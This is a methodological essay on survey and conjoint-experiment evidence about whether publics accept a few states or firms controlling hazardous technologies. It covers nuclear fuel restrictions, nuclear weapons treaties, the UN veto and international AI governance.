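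Egypt and Turkey were the only countries where clearly more people favoured than opposed letting all countries produce nuclear fuel. GlobeScan's president, Doug Miller, thought these results suggested a sense of entitlement to peaceful nuclear technology. Sympathy for Iran can't fully explain the Egyptian answers. Only 38 per cent of Egyptians believed that Iran wanted fuel strictly for energy, while 49 per cent wanted every country to be free to make it, so some supported the right without believing Iran's account.

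### What people agreed to

Respondents who chose the restriction agreed to several things at once, including an offer of fuel that removes much of the practical disadvantage of having no plant. Someone who would have refused the restriction without the fuel gave the same answer as someone who thought it right in itself. In the compliance model, a large gain *g* would produce this answer even if *l*, the weight a person gives to the arrangement being rightful, were zero. In practice, the limits governments face on enrichment come with no general UN guarantee of fuel supply.

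The question also described a system run by the UN. Interviewers did not ask whether the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group or any other small set of states should decide who makes fuel. Some respondents may have liked the restriction because they thought the UN represents everybody. Others may have been thinking of the Security Council, where five states can veto a decision. The poll results don't distinguish between these two groups, so the 52 per cent figure is weak evidence that people accept control by a few.

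The question covered only a ban on new producers, which would let existing ones carry on. Respondents were not told who the existing producers were or asked whether they should keep their plants. Most respondents could also support the ban while giving up little, much as a state can comply with a shallow treaty, because few Kenyans or Chileans in 2006 expected their country to enrich uranium. The Brazilian result is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because Brazil's government was pursuing enrichment. But Brazilians who thought of their country as an existing producer would have lost nothing under the ban.

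The BBC World Service made the result look stronger in its press release. The release quotes the restrictive position as an attempt to "stop countries from developing the capacity to produce nuclear fuel", omitting the word "new" and the promise of fuel. A reader would conclude that about half of respondents had accepted a much harsher deal than the questionnaire offered. The release also counts 20 countries as endorsing the restriction, including India, where 29 per cent chose it. More than half of respondents chose it in only 15 countries.

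Other polls from the period show how much the answer depends on the alternatives offered. The Council on Foreign Relations' *World Opinion on Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an archived digest, reports that publics in a majority of the nations polled would let Iran produce nuclear fuel if it accepted intrusive UN inspections. These publics may have objected more to unsupervised production than to production itself. The permissive position in the BBC poll also mentioned UN oversight, but respondents could easily have imagined something looser than intrusive inspections. The opposing position in that poll also included a supply of nuclear fuel.

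Answers about enforcement vary at least as much. According to the same digest, most publics polled would give the Security Council the right to authorise force against a country developing fuel that could be used for weapons. In the BBC poll, only 11 per cent favoured a military strike if Iran kept producing fuel, while 30 per cent favoured sanctions and 39 per cent wanted diplomacy alone. People can support a power in general and still object to its use in a particular case, so a question about a general rule probably overstates how much enforcement of the rule they would accept.

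Separate questions about supply, supervision and the identity of the enforcer would help, though respondents may still have the whole arrangement in mind when they answer each one. Conjoint experiments are better suited to separating the effects of these features because they vary them at random.

### Who answered

In seven of the 25 countries, including South Korea, Brazil, Egypt and Turkey, GlobeScan's partners interviewed only people in cities. Those four countries produced some of the most striking results. The South Korean sample covered seven cities with 52 per cent of the population, while the Indonesian sample covered five cities with 7 per cent.

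Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a survey covers a fraction *c* of a population, and a share *s* of the people it covers hold some view. The share in the whole population must then lie between

*cs* and *cs* + (1 − *c*)

National support for the restriction is at its lower limit if nobody outside the covered group supports it and at its upper limit if everybody does. For South Korea, with coverage *c* = 0.52 and support within the covered group *s* = 0.76, the range is 40 to 88 per cent. For Indonesia, it is 3 to 96 per cent. Rural people are never unanimous, so the real uncertainty is smaller, but estimating how much smaller requires assumptions about rural opinion, because the poll has no data on it. The BBC's reported margin of error, between 2.5 and 4 points per country, covers only random sampling error among the people its interviewers could have reached.

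The 25-country average also gives Israel the same weight as China. Weighting countries by their 2006 populations would give roughly 43 per cent for the restriction and 35 per cent for freedom to produce, assuming the samples were representative. The majority disappears because about half of the Indian respondents gave neither answer and the Chinese were evenly split. The BBC's claim about "world opinion" therefore depends heavily on the weighting. Among the 18 countries without nuclear weapons, however, weighting by population gives about 53 to 35, almost the same as without weighting.

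The Indian results also show how ignoring people who choose neither answer can mislead. Of the Indian respondents, 22 per cent said neither or that it depended, and 24 per cent did not know or did not answer. People without an opinion have neither accepted nor rejected the restriction, and they may have been about as numerous as either camp, so its 54 to 46 per cent lead among those who picked a side does not establish that the public narrowly accepted it. The published method lists sample sizes, dates and interview modes but not how many people refused to take part, so nobody can tell whether those who refused would have answered differently.

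### Acceptance with conditions

People can accept a restriction and still object that some states are exempt from it. The Canadian polling firm Angus Reid surveyed 1,000 adults in each of six countries for The Simons Foundation's *Global Public Opinion on Nuclear Weapons* (2007). Only two of the six, Germany and Italy, had no nuclear weapons of their own. Most people in both countries agreed that countries without nuclear weapons "should be prevented from developing them" (89 per cent in Germany and 86 per cent in Italy). But 81 per cent of Germans and 69 per cent of Italians also said that their government's goal should be to eliminate nuclear weapons worldwide.

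The figures on prevention and elimination together suggest that most Germans and Italians accept the restriction but want the nuclear-weapon states' exemption to end. The prevention figures alone would suggest that they accept the exemption too. It is unclear whether they tolerate the exemption until it ends. Admiration for the treaty does not explain their support for the restriction, since only 38 per cent of Germans and 24 per cent of Italians thought the NPT effective. Responses to the statement on prevention may also overstate support, because some people agree with almost any statement in a survey. Both countries take part in NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, so their publics' views are a poor guide to opinion in Egypt or Indonesia.

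In September 2020, researchers asked about conditions more directly in a survey of Dutch support for joining the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). The Netherlands belongs to NATO and hosts American nuclear weapons, though its government neither confirms nor denies this, and it was the only country at the final negotiations to vote against the treaty. The 1,603 respondents rated five options separately on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the top three points as support.

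The most popular option, with 59 per cent support, was for the Netherlands to join only when all the nuclear-weapon states did. Joining only together with other European NATO members had 49 per cent support, and joining regardless of what other countries did had 48 per cent. A large majority rejected joining only when the United States did, and 13 per cent said that the Netherlands should never join. Earlier Dutch polls, which mostly asked about joining without mentioning conditions, had found clear support, but some of that support must have come from people who would want the nuclear-weapon states to sign first.

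The condition could mean at least two things. Some respondents may have been willing to give up nuclear protection if the nuclear-weapon states gave up their weapons. Others may have been politely declining, since those states have vowed never to join. The researchers suggest that some people may have thought universal membership was feasible, others may have wanted to express a hope, and others may have wanted to endorse cooperation without having to act on it. They did not ask whether respondents knew how unlikely the condition was to be met, so the survey can't show how common each motive is.

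The percentages also show that some people had no settled view. Support was 59 per cent for joining only with the nuclear-weapon states and 48 per cent for joining regardless, so at least 7 per cent supported both, although the two positions contradict each other. These respondents may have meant only that they would be content with either outcome. A single yes-or-no question would not have revealed this overlap.

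Pollsters could take the same approach to the NPT by asking whether people accept the exemption of the five nuclear-weapon states for another ten years, for fifty years or permanently. A sharp fall in support between ten years and permanently would show that acceptance depends on a promise of disarmament. Little change would suggest that people have stopped expecting disarmament, or never cared about it.

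### Support for a ban and for a national bomb

People may also want their own country to join the few that control a dangerous technology. In *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog (2026) surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries online in June 2023. They asked whether respondents supported the TPNW, described as a treaty that "seeks to ban all nuclear weapons worldwide". Strong majorities did in every country. Support was about 75 per cent in states under American nuclear protection and 77 per cent in non-nuclear states without it. The word "worldwide" helps to explain the high support in NATO countries, because it makes people more likely to imagine that the nuclear-weapon states have joined the treaty, which was the outcome the Dutch liked best.

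The same survey asked whether people would approve if their government decided to build nuclear weapons. In Egypt, 85 per cent said they would, as did 79 per cent in Saudi Arabia, 69 per cent in South Korea, 66 per cent in Turkey and 62 per cent in Indonesia. These majorities must overlap with the majorities for a ban. If Egyptians backed the TPNW at the 77 per cent average for unprotected non-nuclear states, at least 62 per cent of them backed both the ban and an Egyptian bomb.

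Sukin and colleagues think people can support both nuclear disarmament and a bomb for their own country without being confused. They may want deterrence for themselves and disarmament for others, or they may prefer disarmament but want a bomb if it proves impossible. The second view is a consistent objection to the current arrangement, since it holds that either nobody should have the weapons or the respondent's country should have them too. Yet in every country surveyed, a majority would approve of the United States using nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear attack on one of its allies. Many people who want the weapons banned are evidently willing to see a nuclear-weapon state use them in some circumstances, which a single question about approval or disarmament would not have shown.

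South Korea belongs to the NPT, relies on American protection and has no nuclear weapons, but 69 per cent of respondents would approve if the government built them. The question did not mention sanctions or the risk to the alliance with the United States, so it left out the penalty, *p*, in the compliance model. Approval then means only that respondents think the value of the bomb, *v*, exceeds *g* + *l*. Because North Korea has nuclear weapons, a South Korean might value the bomb enough to approve of it even while thinking the NPT broadly justified. The 69 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that people want a bomb, but much weaker evidence that they think the treaty is wrongful.

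The 2023 result does not necessarily conflict with the 76 per cent of urban South Koreans who wanted the UN to stop new producers of nuclear fuel in 2006. Opinion may have changed in the 17 years between, during which North Korea tested several nuclear weapons. The questions also differ in whom they would restrict, since respondents in 2006 could think of Iran or North Korea, whereas in 2023 the subject was their own country. People often approve of a rule for others that they would not want for themselves. Acceptance of control by a few should therefore include accepting one's own exclusion from the few, but polls rarely measure this.

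Measured support for acquiring nuclear weapons also depends on the answer options. GlobeScan's *Global Attitudes toward Nuclear Weapons*, covering 27 countries without them, reports 36 per cent in favour of their country developing them, 37 per cent against and 27 per cent neutral. Sukin and colleagues reduced each answer to approval or disapproval, which makes opinion look firmer. Results also vary with the countries surveyed. The Miami Herald reported a poll of 9,419 European adults in which opponents of a national weapons programme outnumbered supporters in all five countries without nuclear weapons.

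A more basic problem is that people may not know whether their own country has nuclear weapons. GlobeScan found that in many non-nuclear states, large proportions of respondents either wrongly believed it did or did not know. Someone who thinks their country already has the bomb will answer a question about stopping "new" countries from getting it as if their country were one of the few in control. Pollsters could ask about this first and report misinformed respondents separately, but the remaining results would then describe a better-informed public than the one that exists.

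Another possible explanation for the very high figures from Egypt and Saudi Arabia is that respondents gave the safe answer. They were asked whether they would approve of something their government had decided, and in an authoritarian state it is safer to approve. This would be preference falsification of the sort Kuran described, though it would exaggerate rejection of the nuclear order rather than acceptance of it. List experiments could test for it. Without them, the Egyptian figure is better evidence that the government could find public backing for a bomb than of how many Egyptians privately want one.

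### Elites

Few citizens know these arrangements well, so there is a case for surveying the officials, legislators and experts who do. The South Korean evidence suggests that they can differ from the public in either direction. Three-quarters of urban South Koreans endorsed a limit on new fuel producers in 2006, but South Korean leaders, in Tannenwald's account, resented the American limits on their own enrichment. The public would also approve of a South Korean bomb, which successive governments have not built. A researcher relying on public polls would have missed the officials' resentment over enrichment and expected a weapons programme that does not exist.

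Large public surveys sometimes contain a rough substitute for an elite sample. Sukin and colleagues checked whether support for both disarmament and deterrence came from people who knew little about the subject. It persisted when they looked only at veterans, people with graduate degrees or people who said they worked in policy-related fields. This weakens the view that the public's mixed answers come only from ignorance. But a policy-related job could be in housing or education, and few of these respondents can have been involved in nuclear diplomacy.

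Elite surveys face worse sampling problems than public ones. A national pollster can use the census to correct a sample that has too few young men. No census covers a country's nuclear policy elite, so researchers have to define the group themselves, which means deciding whose acceptance counts. Retired ambassadors and professors are easier to reach than serving officials, who may need permission to take part and may then repeat the official line. A promise of anonymity is also hard to believe when only six people in a ministry work on non-proliferation.

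Refusals make this worse. The limits used for the urban samples apply here too, with *c* as the share of people who respond. Suppose a researcher approaches 1,000 officials, 200 reply, and 60 per cent of those accept the arrangement. Acceptance among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 12 to 92 per cent. As with rural Koreans, the extremes are implausible, but officials who don't reply are likely to differ from those who do, because people who find the arrangement embarrassing to defend or dangerous to criticise have more reason to ignore the questionnaire. Researchers can narrow the range a little by comparing early replies with those that came only after several reminders, on the assumption that reluctant respondents resemble people who never reply.

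Elite and public surveys aren't independent evidence. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) examined how public opinion shapes what elites believe and prefer about using nuclear weapons, and Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog cite it as evidence that leaders respond to the public. People in turn take cues on foreign policy from politicians and the media. If surveys of officials and voters both find acceptance, one group may have persuaded the other, so the two results deserve less weight than two independent findings would.

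Disagreement between a government's position and public opinion can be more useful than agreement. The Dutch parliament has called on its government several times to explore joining the TPNW, but the government has rejected joining alone. In the 2020 survey, 67 per cent of people who voted for the governing parties opposed the idea of joining regardless of what others did. The government's refusal therefore matched the views of most of its voters, even though 48 per cent of the whole public disagreed. Before attributing such a gap to pressure from allies, it is worth checking whose opinion the government depends on.

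### Trust in the states that would regulate AI

Surveys on AI mostly measure trust. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. A median of 53 per cent of adults trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Median distrust was 34, 48 and 60 per cent respectively. Pew's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* reports that a median of 55 per cent trusted their own governments, ranging from 22 per cent in Greece to 89 per cent in India.

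The United States and China, which lead in building the most capable models, were trusted less than the EU, which has few of the leading companies. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Kenya, India and Israel trusted the United States to regulate AI, while people in most of the European countries surveyed did not. More people trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, but only 7 per cent of Japanese adults trusted it.

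Much of this may reflect general feelings about the countries. In Turkey, 57 per cent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. For China, the figures were 55 and 21 per cent. Few Turks can know much about American AI policy, so it seems likely that many of them answered a question about AI by recalling what they thought of America. The link would be no cause for concern if people liked a country because they thought it governed well, but that explanation seems less likely.

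Even an informed answer would measure only confidence in a regulator's performance. Someone could trust the United States to regulate AI effectively and still deny that Washington has any right to decide which Kenyan or Turkish firms can use a model. Pew Research Center also asked about regulating the use of AI, but the companies that build the most capable models make many decisions about who gets access.

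Newer surveys suggest that these figures may be out of date. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) draws on interviews in three dozen countries between February and May 2026. Its results are not about AI, but if trust on AI still follows general favourability, the American lead over China has probably narrowed since 2025. The South China Morning Post's *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026) reports on an AI poll of over 18,000 people in 15 countries by the consultancy Public First. Respondents in 11 of the countries saw China as the leader, but China lagged in trust in its models, so people do not simply trust whichever country they think is ahead.

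Even a survey about AI and national power may not cover who should control the technology. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries whether they supported six military uses of AI, from non-lethal decision support to weapons that kill without human control. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. The researchers did not ask who should hold the technology or decide who else may have it. A respondent in Taiwan or Spain could favour autonomous surveillance and still object if only American and Chinese firms could provide it.

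### Asking a controller's own public

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) came closer to the question of who should control AI, but it surveyed Americans. The survey, for the research organisation RAND, reached 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. Americans are citizens of a state that controls the technology, but most of them have no more say than Kenyans do in what a San Francisco company does with its models.

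Respondents rated how important it was that someone monitor and oversee the most capable systems, and 78 per cent gave it at least 6 out of 10. They then said whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" such systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose one of the arrangements, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

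Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion or preferring not to answer. That may be right for many respondents, since the subject was new to them. But the phrase literally means rejecting every option listed, and no option suited people who think nobody should operate systems that rival human abilities. They could hardly choose "no oversight", so "none of the above" was their natural answer. This response, the most popular one, might therefore reflect either widespread indifference or widespread rejection, which have opposite implications for acceptance. A separate "don't know" option would have distinguished the two.

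The paper also describes the answers as preferences about oversight, although the question was about managing and operating the systems. People may want a company to run a model and a government to supervise it. Respondents could name only their first choice, so the survey can't show which other options they would accept. Someone who most trusts a multinational partnership might find control by the US government either acceptable or intolerable.

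The survey gives some idea of why people prefer different controllers. Its statistical model estimates how each attitude changes the odds of choosing an arrangement over "none of the above", holding other attitudes and demographic traits constant. Each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23 per cent. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14 per cent and private firms by about 11 per cent. Some Americans may therefore accept national control because they fear who would lead otherwise. People in countries with no prospect of leading in AI lack that reason, so American answers are a poor guide to theirs.

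Comparisons over time need care, because small differences between questions can look like changes in opinion. In the RAND survey, 72 per cent of Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (June 2026), only 43 per cent called it extremely or very important, but another 34 per cent called it somewhat important, for a total of 77 per cent. Someone who answered "somewhat important" could easily have given a 6 or 7 on RAND's scale, so the lower Pew figure need not mean that support for American dominance collapsed.

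## Survey experiments

About half of the respondents in the 2006 poll on nuclear fuel chose a restriction that came with a fuel supply and a role for the UN. Researchers can test which part of such a package increases support by varying the parts at random in a survey experiment.

Suppose researchers want to know whether people mind if one state, instead of a group of states, controls uranium enrichment. They could compare people who believe one state is in charge with people who believe a group is, but those people probably also differ in politics, education and knowledge. In an experiment, a computer picks at random which controller each respondent reads about. With enough respondents, the two sets of people are alike on average in everything else, including their views of America or nuclear power. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference in controller caused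 it.

A conjoint experiment varies several features of a proposal at once. Each respondent sees two proposals side by side, each with a random combination of features, and says which is better, usually several times. Inspections are equally likely to accompany one-state control and group control, so a preference for inspections can't bias the comparison between the two.

Respondents can still fill in missing details when an experiment is randomised. Someone who reads that China would be in control may assume that inspections would be lax, and the measured effect of "China" then includes that assumption. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China and found that people in both countries trusted their own government most on AI and the rival's least. So responses to a named controller depend a good deal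 on national feeling. Experimenters can reduce the problem by stating details that respondents would otherwise guess, but they can't remove it.

### Reading a marginal mean

Researchers usually report conjoint results as *marginal means*. When respondents choose between two proposals, a feature's marginal mean is how often they choose proposals that have it, averaged over the other features. The proposals in the following invented example vary in who controls enrichment and whether there are inspections.

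| Percentage of times chosen | With inspections | Without inspections | Marginal mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of states controls | 65 | 45 | 55 |
| One state controls | 55 | 35 | 45 |
| Marginal mean | 60 | 40 | 50 |

Moving control from one state to a group raises the chance that people choose a proposal by 10 percentage points, and adding inspections raises it by 20. The average chance across all proposals has to be 50 percent because respondents choose exactly one proposal from each pair.

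Choices between two proposals show which one people prefer, but not whether they accept it. A respondent who finds both outrageous still has to choose one, and so does a respondent who would be happy with either. The figure of 45 for one-state control therefore does not mean that 45 per cent of people accept it. Measuring acceptance requires asking about each proposal separately.

A marginal mean also does not show how many people prefer each option. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* treats the average effect of a feature as an aggregation of many individuals' preferences, and an average can hide how those preferences divide. Suppose 40 per cent of respondents always choose the group of states when the two proposals differ on this point, while the other 60 per cent choose the single state 55 times in 100. The group of states would then win 67 per cent of the comparisons,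 although most respondents lean towards the single state.

### Seven countries on AI rules

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment to study how people want governments or companies to regulate AI. In December 2025, the polling company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults from its online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Respondents compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in their objective (people's safety or technological innovation), who would develop the rules (government authorities or technology firms) and whether the rules would be national or international.

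Safety had the largest effect, with proposals that put it first about 12 points more likely to win than those that put innovation first. The gaps in favour of government authorities and international rules were 3 points each.

These gaps would look larger if every pair of proposals had differed on every feature. The survey software ruled out only identical pairs, so the two proposals shared any given feature in about three pairs out of seven, and those pairs cannot be used to measure preferences on that feature. In the remaining pairs, the published estimates imply that respondents chose safety about 61 per cent of the time and international rules about 53 per cent of the time, so their preference for international rules was slight.

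The table shows each country's gaps in percentage points. A minus sign means the preference is reversed. Estimates in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | (1.3) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | (3.0) | (1.6) | 5.4 |
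| South Africa | 14.2 | (−3.0) | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | (0.4) |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The Indian figures are especially uncertain. Few Indians with little schooling belong to online panels, so Dynata had to weight some of those it reached as 17 people each. Lundgren and Tallberg report that the Indian and Chinese preferences for safety become significant without the weights, but the unweighted Indian sample is much better educated than the country's population.

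The gap in favour of international rules also varied by subject. It was 5 points for warfare but only about 2 for the workplace and for policing. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to military AI's effects on people across borders. The military result is the most relevant for measuring acceptance of control by a few, because warfare is the closest of the three subjects to a hazardous capability.

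Many respondents paid little attention, and 39 per cent failed a check that required them to ignore the apparent question and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed, so carelessness probably weakened the results without changing their direction. Respondents also picked the first proposal in 56 per cent of pairs, regardless of its content. Because features were assigned at random, this habit did not bias the comparisons. But it gave the first proposal a lead of almost 12 points, about four times the effect of making the rules international.

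Some opinions may have formed during the survey. Compared with the first of the three subjects that a respondent saw, the preference for government over firms was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. The preference averaged only 2.9 points over all three, so it must have been close to zero in the first. Respondents may have worked out what they thought as they compared more proposals, or they may have settled on a simple rule to get through the remaining pairs.

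Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with people who had none of the three. The elite group cared less about safety and more about having government in charge, but the two groups hardly differed over national and international rules. Few of the elite respondents can have had any part in AI policy, so the comparison does little to make up for the lack of good surveys of officials.

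### Did these publics reject control by two powers?

The last column of the table shows that the publics of China and the United States, the two leaders in AI, were the only ones that did not favour international rules. This does not by itself show that the other publics reject control by those two countries.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because control by two powers, the United States and China, was not one of the options. Respondents read that some proposals involved "rules set nationally by each country" and others "rules agreed internationally by many countries". A Brazilian who chose national rules was choosing for Brazil to set its own rules.

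Two Brazilians might both like international rules best but disagree about American and Chinese control. One would prefer it to separate national rules, perhaps because she thinks a patchwork of rules would be dangerous. The other would prefer almost anything to it. A researcher on acceptance wants to measure this disagreement, but the two would give the same answers to every question about the level of regulation.

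An international agreement might also leave the two leaders with most of the power. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many countries have agreed to, gives five of them a special position. A respondent who chose international AI rules may have pictured an equal vote for every state, or a treaty that only the two leading powers had drafted.

The comparison between governments and firms is a little closer to the control that AI companies have, and Brazilians slightly preferred firms. But in both Brazil and South Africa, the preference for firms appeared only for the workplace. The proposals also described "technology firms" writing rules, without specifying which firms or whether they could refuse anyone access. A Brazilian could trust local software companies to write rules for offices without accepting that a few American companies may decide who can use their most capable models.

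The experiment offers some evidence about the publics of the leading AI powers, China and the United States, which had the two lowest figures for international rules. If AI leadership had nothing to do with the results, this would happen by chance about once in 21 times. This is suggestive, but the two countries differ from the other five in other ways, such as the size of their economies. Lundgren and Tallberg compare the result to findings from trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. People who expect their own state to do well alone may see less need to share decisions. If so, self-interest may also explain why the other publics prefer international rules, since such rules would give their countries a say.

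Americans' support for international rules may depend on the alternative. In a poll reported in fathomai's *AI Governance*, Americans favoured international coordination on artificial general intelligence over the United States keeping full control of its AI trajectory by 49 to 41. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans had no clear preference between international rules and each country setting its own.

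Respondents also rated every proposal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant neither support nor opposition. These ratings are more useful than the choices between proposals for judging what people would tolerate. The least popular combination, in which technology firms wrote national rules to promote innovation, still averaged about 4.5, and the most popular averaged about 4.8. People can evidently pass over an arrangement in favour of a better one without opposing it, so treating every losing option as rejected would greatly overstate opposition. The ratings probably understate it, though, because some respondents give almost anything a favourable score.

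### Naming the states in charge

An earlier experiment did name possible leaders. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. Their proposals for international AI governance varied in how many of the world's 195 countries would take part (40, 80, 120 or 160), who would lead the drafting (the UN, the United States, China, the European Union, or India and Brazil together), how strictly the rules would be enforced and which risks they would cover.

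The strongest preference was for broad participation. People in all six countries preferred the UN to lead, and there was strong support for some kind of enforcement. These results are preliminary and come from a set of slides.

Gallego and colleagues varied how many countries would take part but not which ones, so the experiment can't show whether people would prefer 40 countries that included the United States and China to 160 that left them out. It is also unclear why people wanted more countries. Gallego and colleagues point out that broad agreements may seem more effective. Someone could therefore prefer 160 members because a regime with 40 would leave too many places for dangerous work to continue, yet might be content for two states to run a regime that covered everybody.

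The preference for the UN is better evidence because it comes from a direct comparison of named controllers. It holds even in the United States and China, where Li found that people trusted their own governments most. The two findings are compatible if people trust their own government to look after them but doubt that the rest of the world would follow rules their government wrote.

But the result still only ranks the leaders against each other. When five possible leaders appear equally often, their marginal means must average 50. If respondents chose UN-led proposals 56 per cent of the time, the other four leaders would have to average 48.5, even if people found all five acceptable. A figure below 50 for the United States would mean only that American leadership was less popular than the average of the alternatives. If the researchers had left the UN off the list, the American figure would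 probably have been higher, even with no change in what people thought of American leadership.

Leading the writing of a proposal also gives a state much less power than deciding who may have a technology, because other governments still have to sign the proposal.

The experiment is limited in what it can show about countries without control over advanced AI, because it leaves out those whose firms and governments have the least influence over it. The six countries it covers account for more than three-quarters of the world's investment in AI, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

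Researchers should be careful about relying on a single type of question, because different types can give different results. When Gallego and colleagues asked people directly which AI risks worried them most, autonomous weapons and job losses ranked highest. In the conjoint experiment, however, people gave more support to agreements that protected personal data. Gallego and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they suggested that people may think international rules work better for privacy. If so, preferences between agreements depend partly on what respondents think an agreement can achieve, and answers about who should control a technology may too.

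### The veto as an existing privilege

*Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, 2022) reported a 2019 conjoint experiment that tested public opinion on a privilege a few states already hold, the veto of the Security Council's five permanent members. The 7,610 respondents, in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States, chose between alternative versions of the UN that varied along nine dimensions, including how countries' votes would count, how binding decisions would be and which states, if any, would have a veto.

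On average, respondents did not favour abolishing the veto. *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, published by Good Authority, reports that people in China, Russia and the United States tended to support their own governments' veto, while people in Argentina, India and Spain disliked the present arrangement. Both groups supported giving a veto to other major countries.

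The veto experiment comes closer than either AI experiment to measuring whether people accept a privileged few, because respondents could choose to keep the veto, abolish it or extend it to more states. The answers from Argentina, India and Spain suggest that many people object more to who belongs to the privileged group than to its existence. Asking only whether the veto is fair would not have shown this, because people who want to abolish it and people who want more states to have it could both say no.

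It is less certain how strongly people in those three countries object to the current veto. In Democracy Without Borders' *International survey* (2022), Ghassim describes them as significantly less supportive of keeping it than people in the permanent members, which is a weaker claim than saying they dislike it. Support could be much lower in Spain than in Russia and still be considerable. The experiment also compared the current veto with other options, so "dislike" may mean only that people preferred one of those.

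Self-interest could explain much of the pattern. Ghassim and colleagues found that preferences varied with whether the respondent's country would gain or lose influence from a reform. Indians might reasonably expect their country to be among the "other major countries" that received a veto. Spaniards have less reason to expect this, so if they wanted to extend the veto as much as Indians did, hope of gaining a veto for their own country would be a poor explanation.

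The result may not carry over to hazardous technologies. A person could consistently want India to have a veto and no more countries to have nuclear weapons, since an extra veto slows the Security Council while an extra arsenal adds a way for a war to become catastrophic. But respondents had little sympathy for letting states ignore collective rules. In all six countries, the least popular proposal was to make UN decisions binding only on members that accepted them voluntarily.

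### Counting views that people hide

Conjoint experiments partly conceal respondents' views, because a person who picks a proposal without a veto for China could have picked it for any of its other features. A *list experiment* conceals them more, and is designed to detect preference falsification in public opinion when people might be afraid or embarrassed to state their views.

Researchers split the sample at random. One half sees a list of four harmless statements, such as "I follow the news every day", and reports how many are true, but not which ones. The other half sees the same four and a sensitive fifth, such as "I think the five nuclear-weapon states have no right to their weapons". Suppose the average count is 2.0 in the first group and 2.3 in the second. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the extra 0.3 comes from the fifth statement. Researchers can therefore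 estimate that about 30 per cent of people hold the view without asking anyone to admit it directly.

Privacy costs a great deal of precision, because the differences in how people answer the harmless statements add noise. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group and the counts have a standard deviation of 1 in both. The standard error of the difference is then

√(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.045

and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 39 per cent. If the same 2,000 people had answered a direct question and 30 per cent had agreed, the interval would be 28 to 32 per cent. A list experiment would need about 38,000 respondents to be as precise.

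The imprecision matters because researchers usually want to compare the list experiment's estimate with the result of asking people directly. If 20 per cent of another 2,000 people criticised the five states when asked directly, the list experiment would suggest that another 10 per cent hid their criticism. With these samples, the true gap could be between about 1 and 19 points. The researchers could say that some people were probably hiding their views, but not whether they were a few of the critics or half of them.

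The method also assumes that people answer the harmless statements the same way whether or not the sensitive one is included, and that they count the sensitive one honestly. People to whom all five statements apply have the most reason to misreport, because a count of five reveals that the sensitive one applies to them. If 5 per cent of people are in that position and report four instead, the estimate falls from 30 to 25 per cent. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that seldom all apply to the same person.

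Careless answers bias the estimate in the opposite direction. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four and 2.5 on a list of five, so half of them will appear to hold the view. If a fifth of respondents did this and 30 per cent of the rest held the view, the estimate would be 34 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the rest held it, the estimate would be 14 per cent, almost three times too high. When so many people fail a simple attention check, a small amount of apparent hidden dissent in a list experiment may be due only to carelessness.

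List experiments would be most useful for measuring acceptance of the nuclear order in countries where answers to direct questions are suspect. If a list experiment put Egyptian approval of a national bomb at 50 per cent, compared with the 85 per cent who approved when asked directly, fear of contradicting the government would be a likely reason for the gap.

### A direct test of acceptance

In none of these experiments were people offered control of a hazardous technology by a few outsiders as an option and asked whether it was justified. A conjoint experiment could do this. For example, respondents could consider proposals for controlling AI models that could help someone make biological weapons, knowing that their own country would not be among the controllers. Each proposal would combine one version of each feature in this table.

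| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Who decides which countries may use the models | The United States; the United States and China; a few companies; a UN agency in which every state votes |
| Access for other countries | None; at the controllers' discretion; guaranteed for peaceful use |
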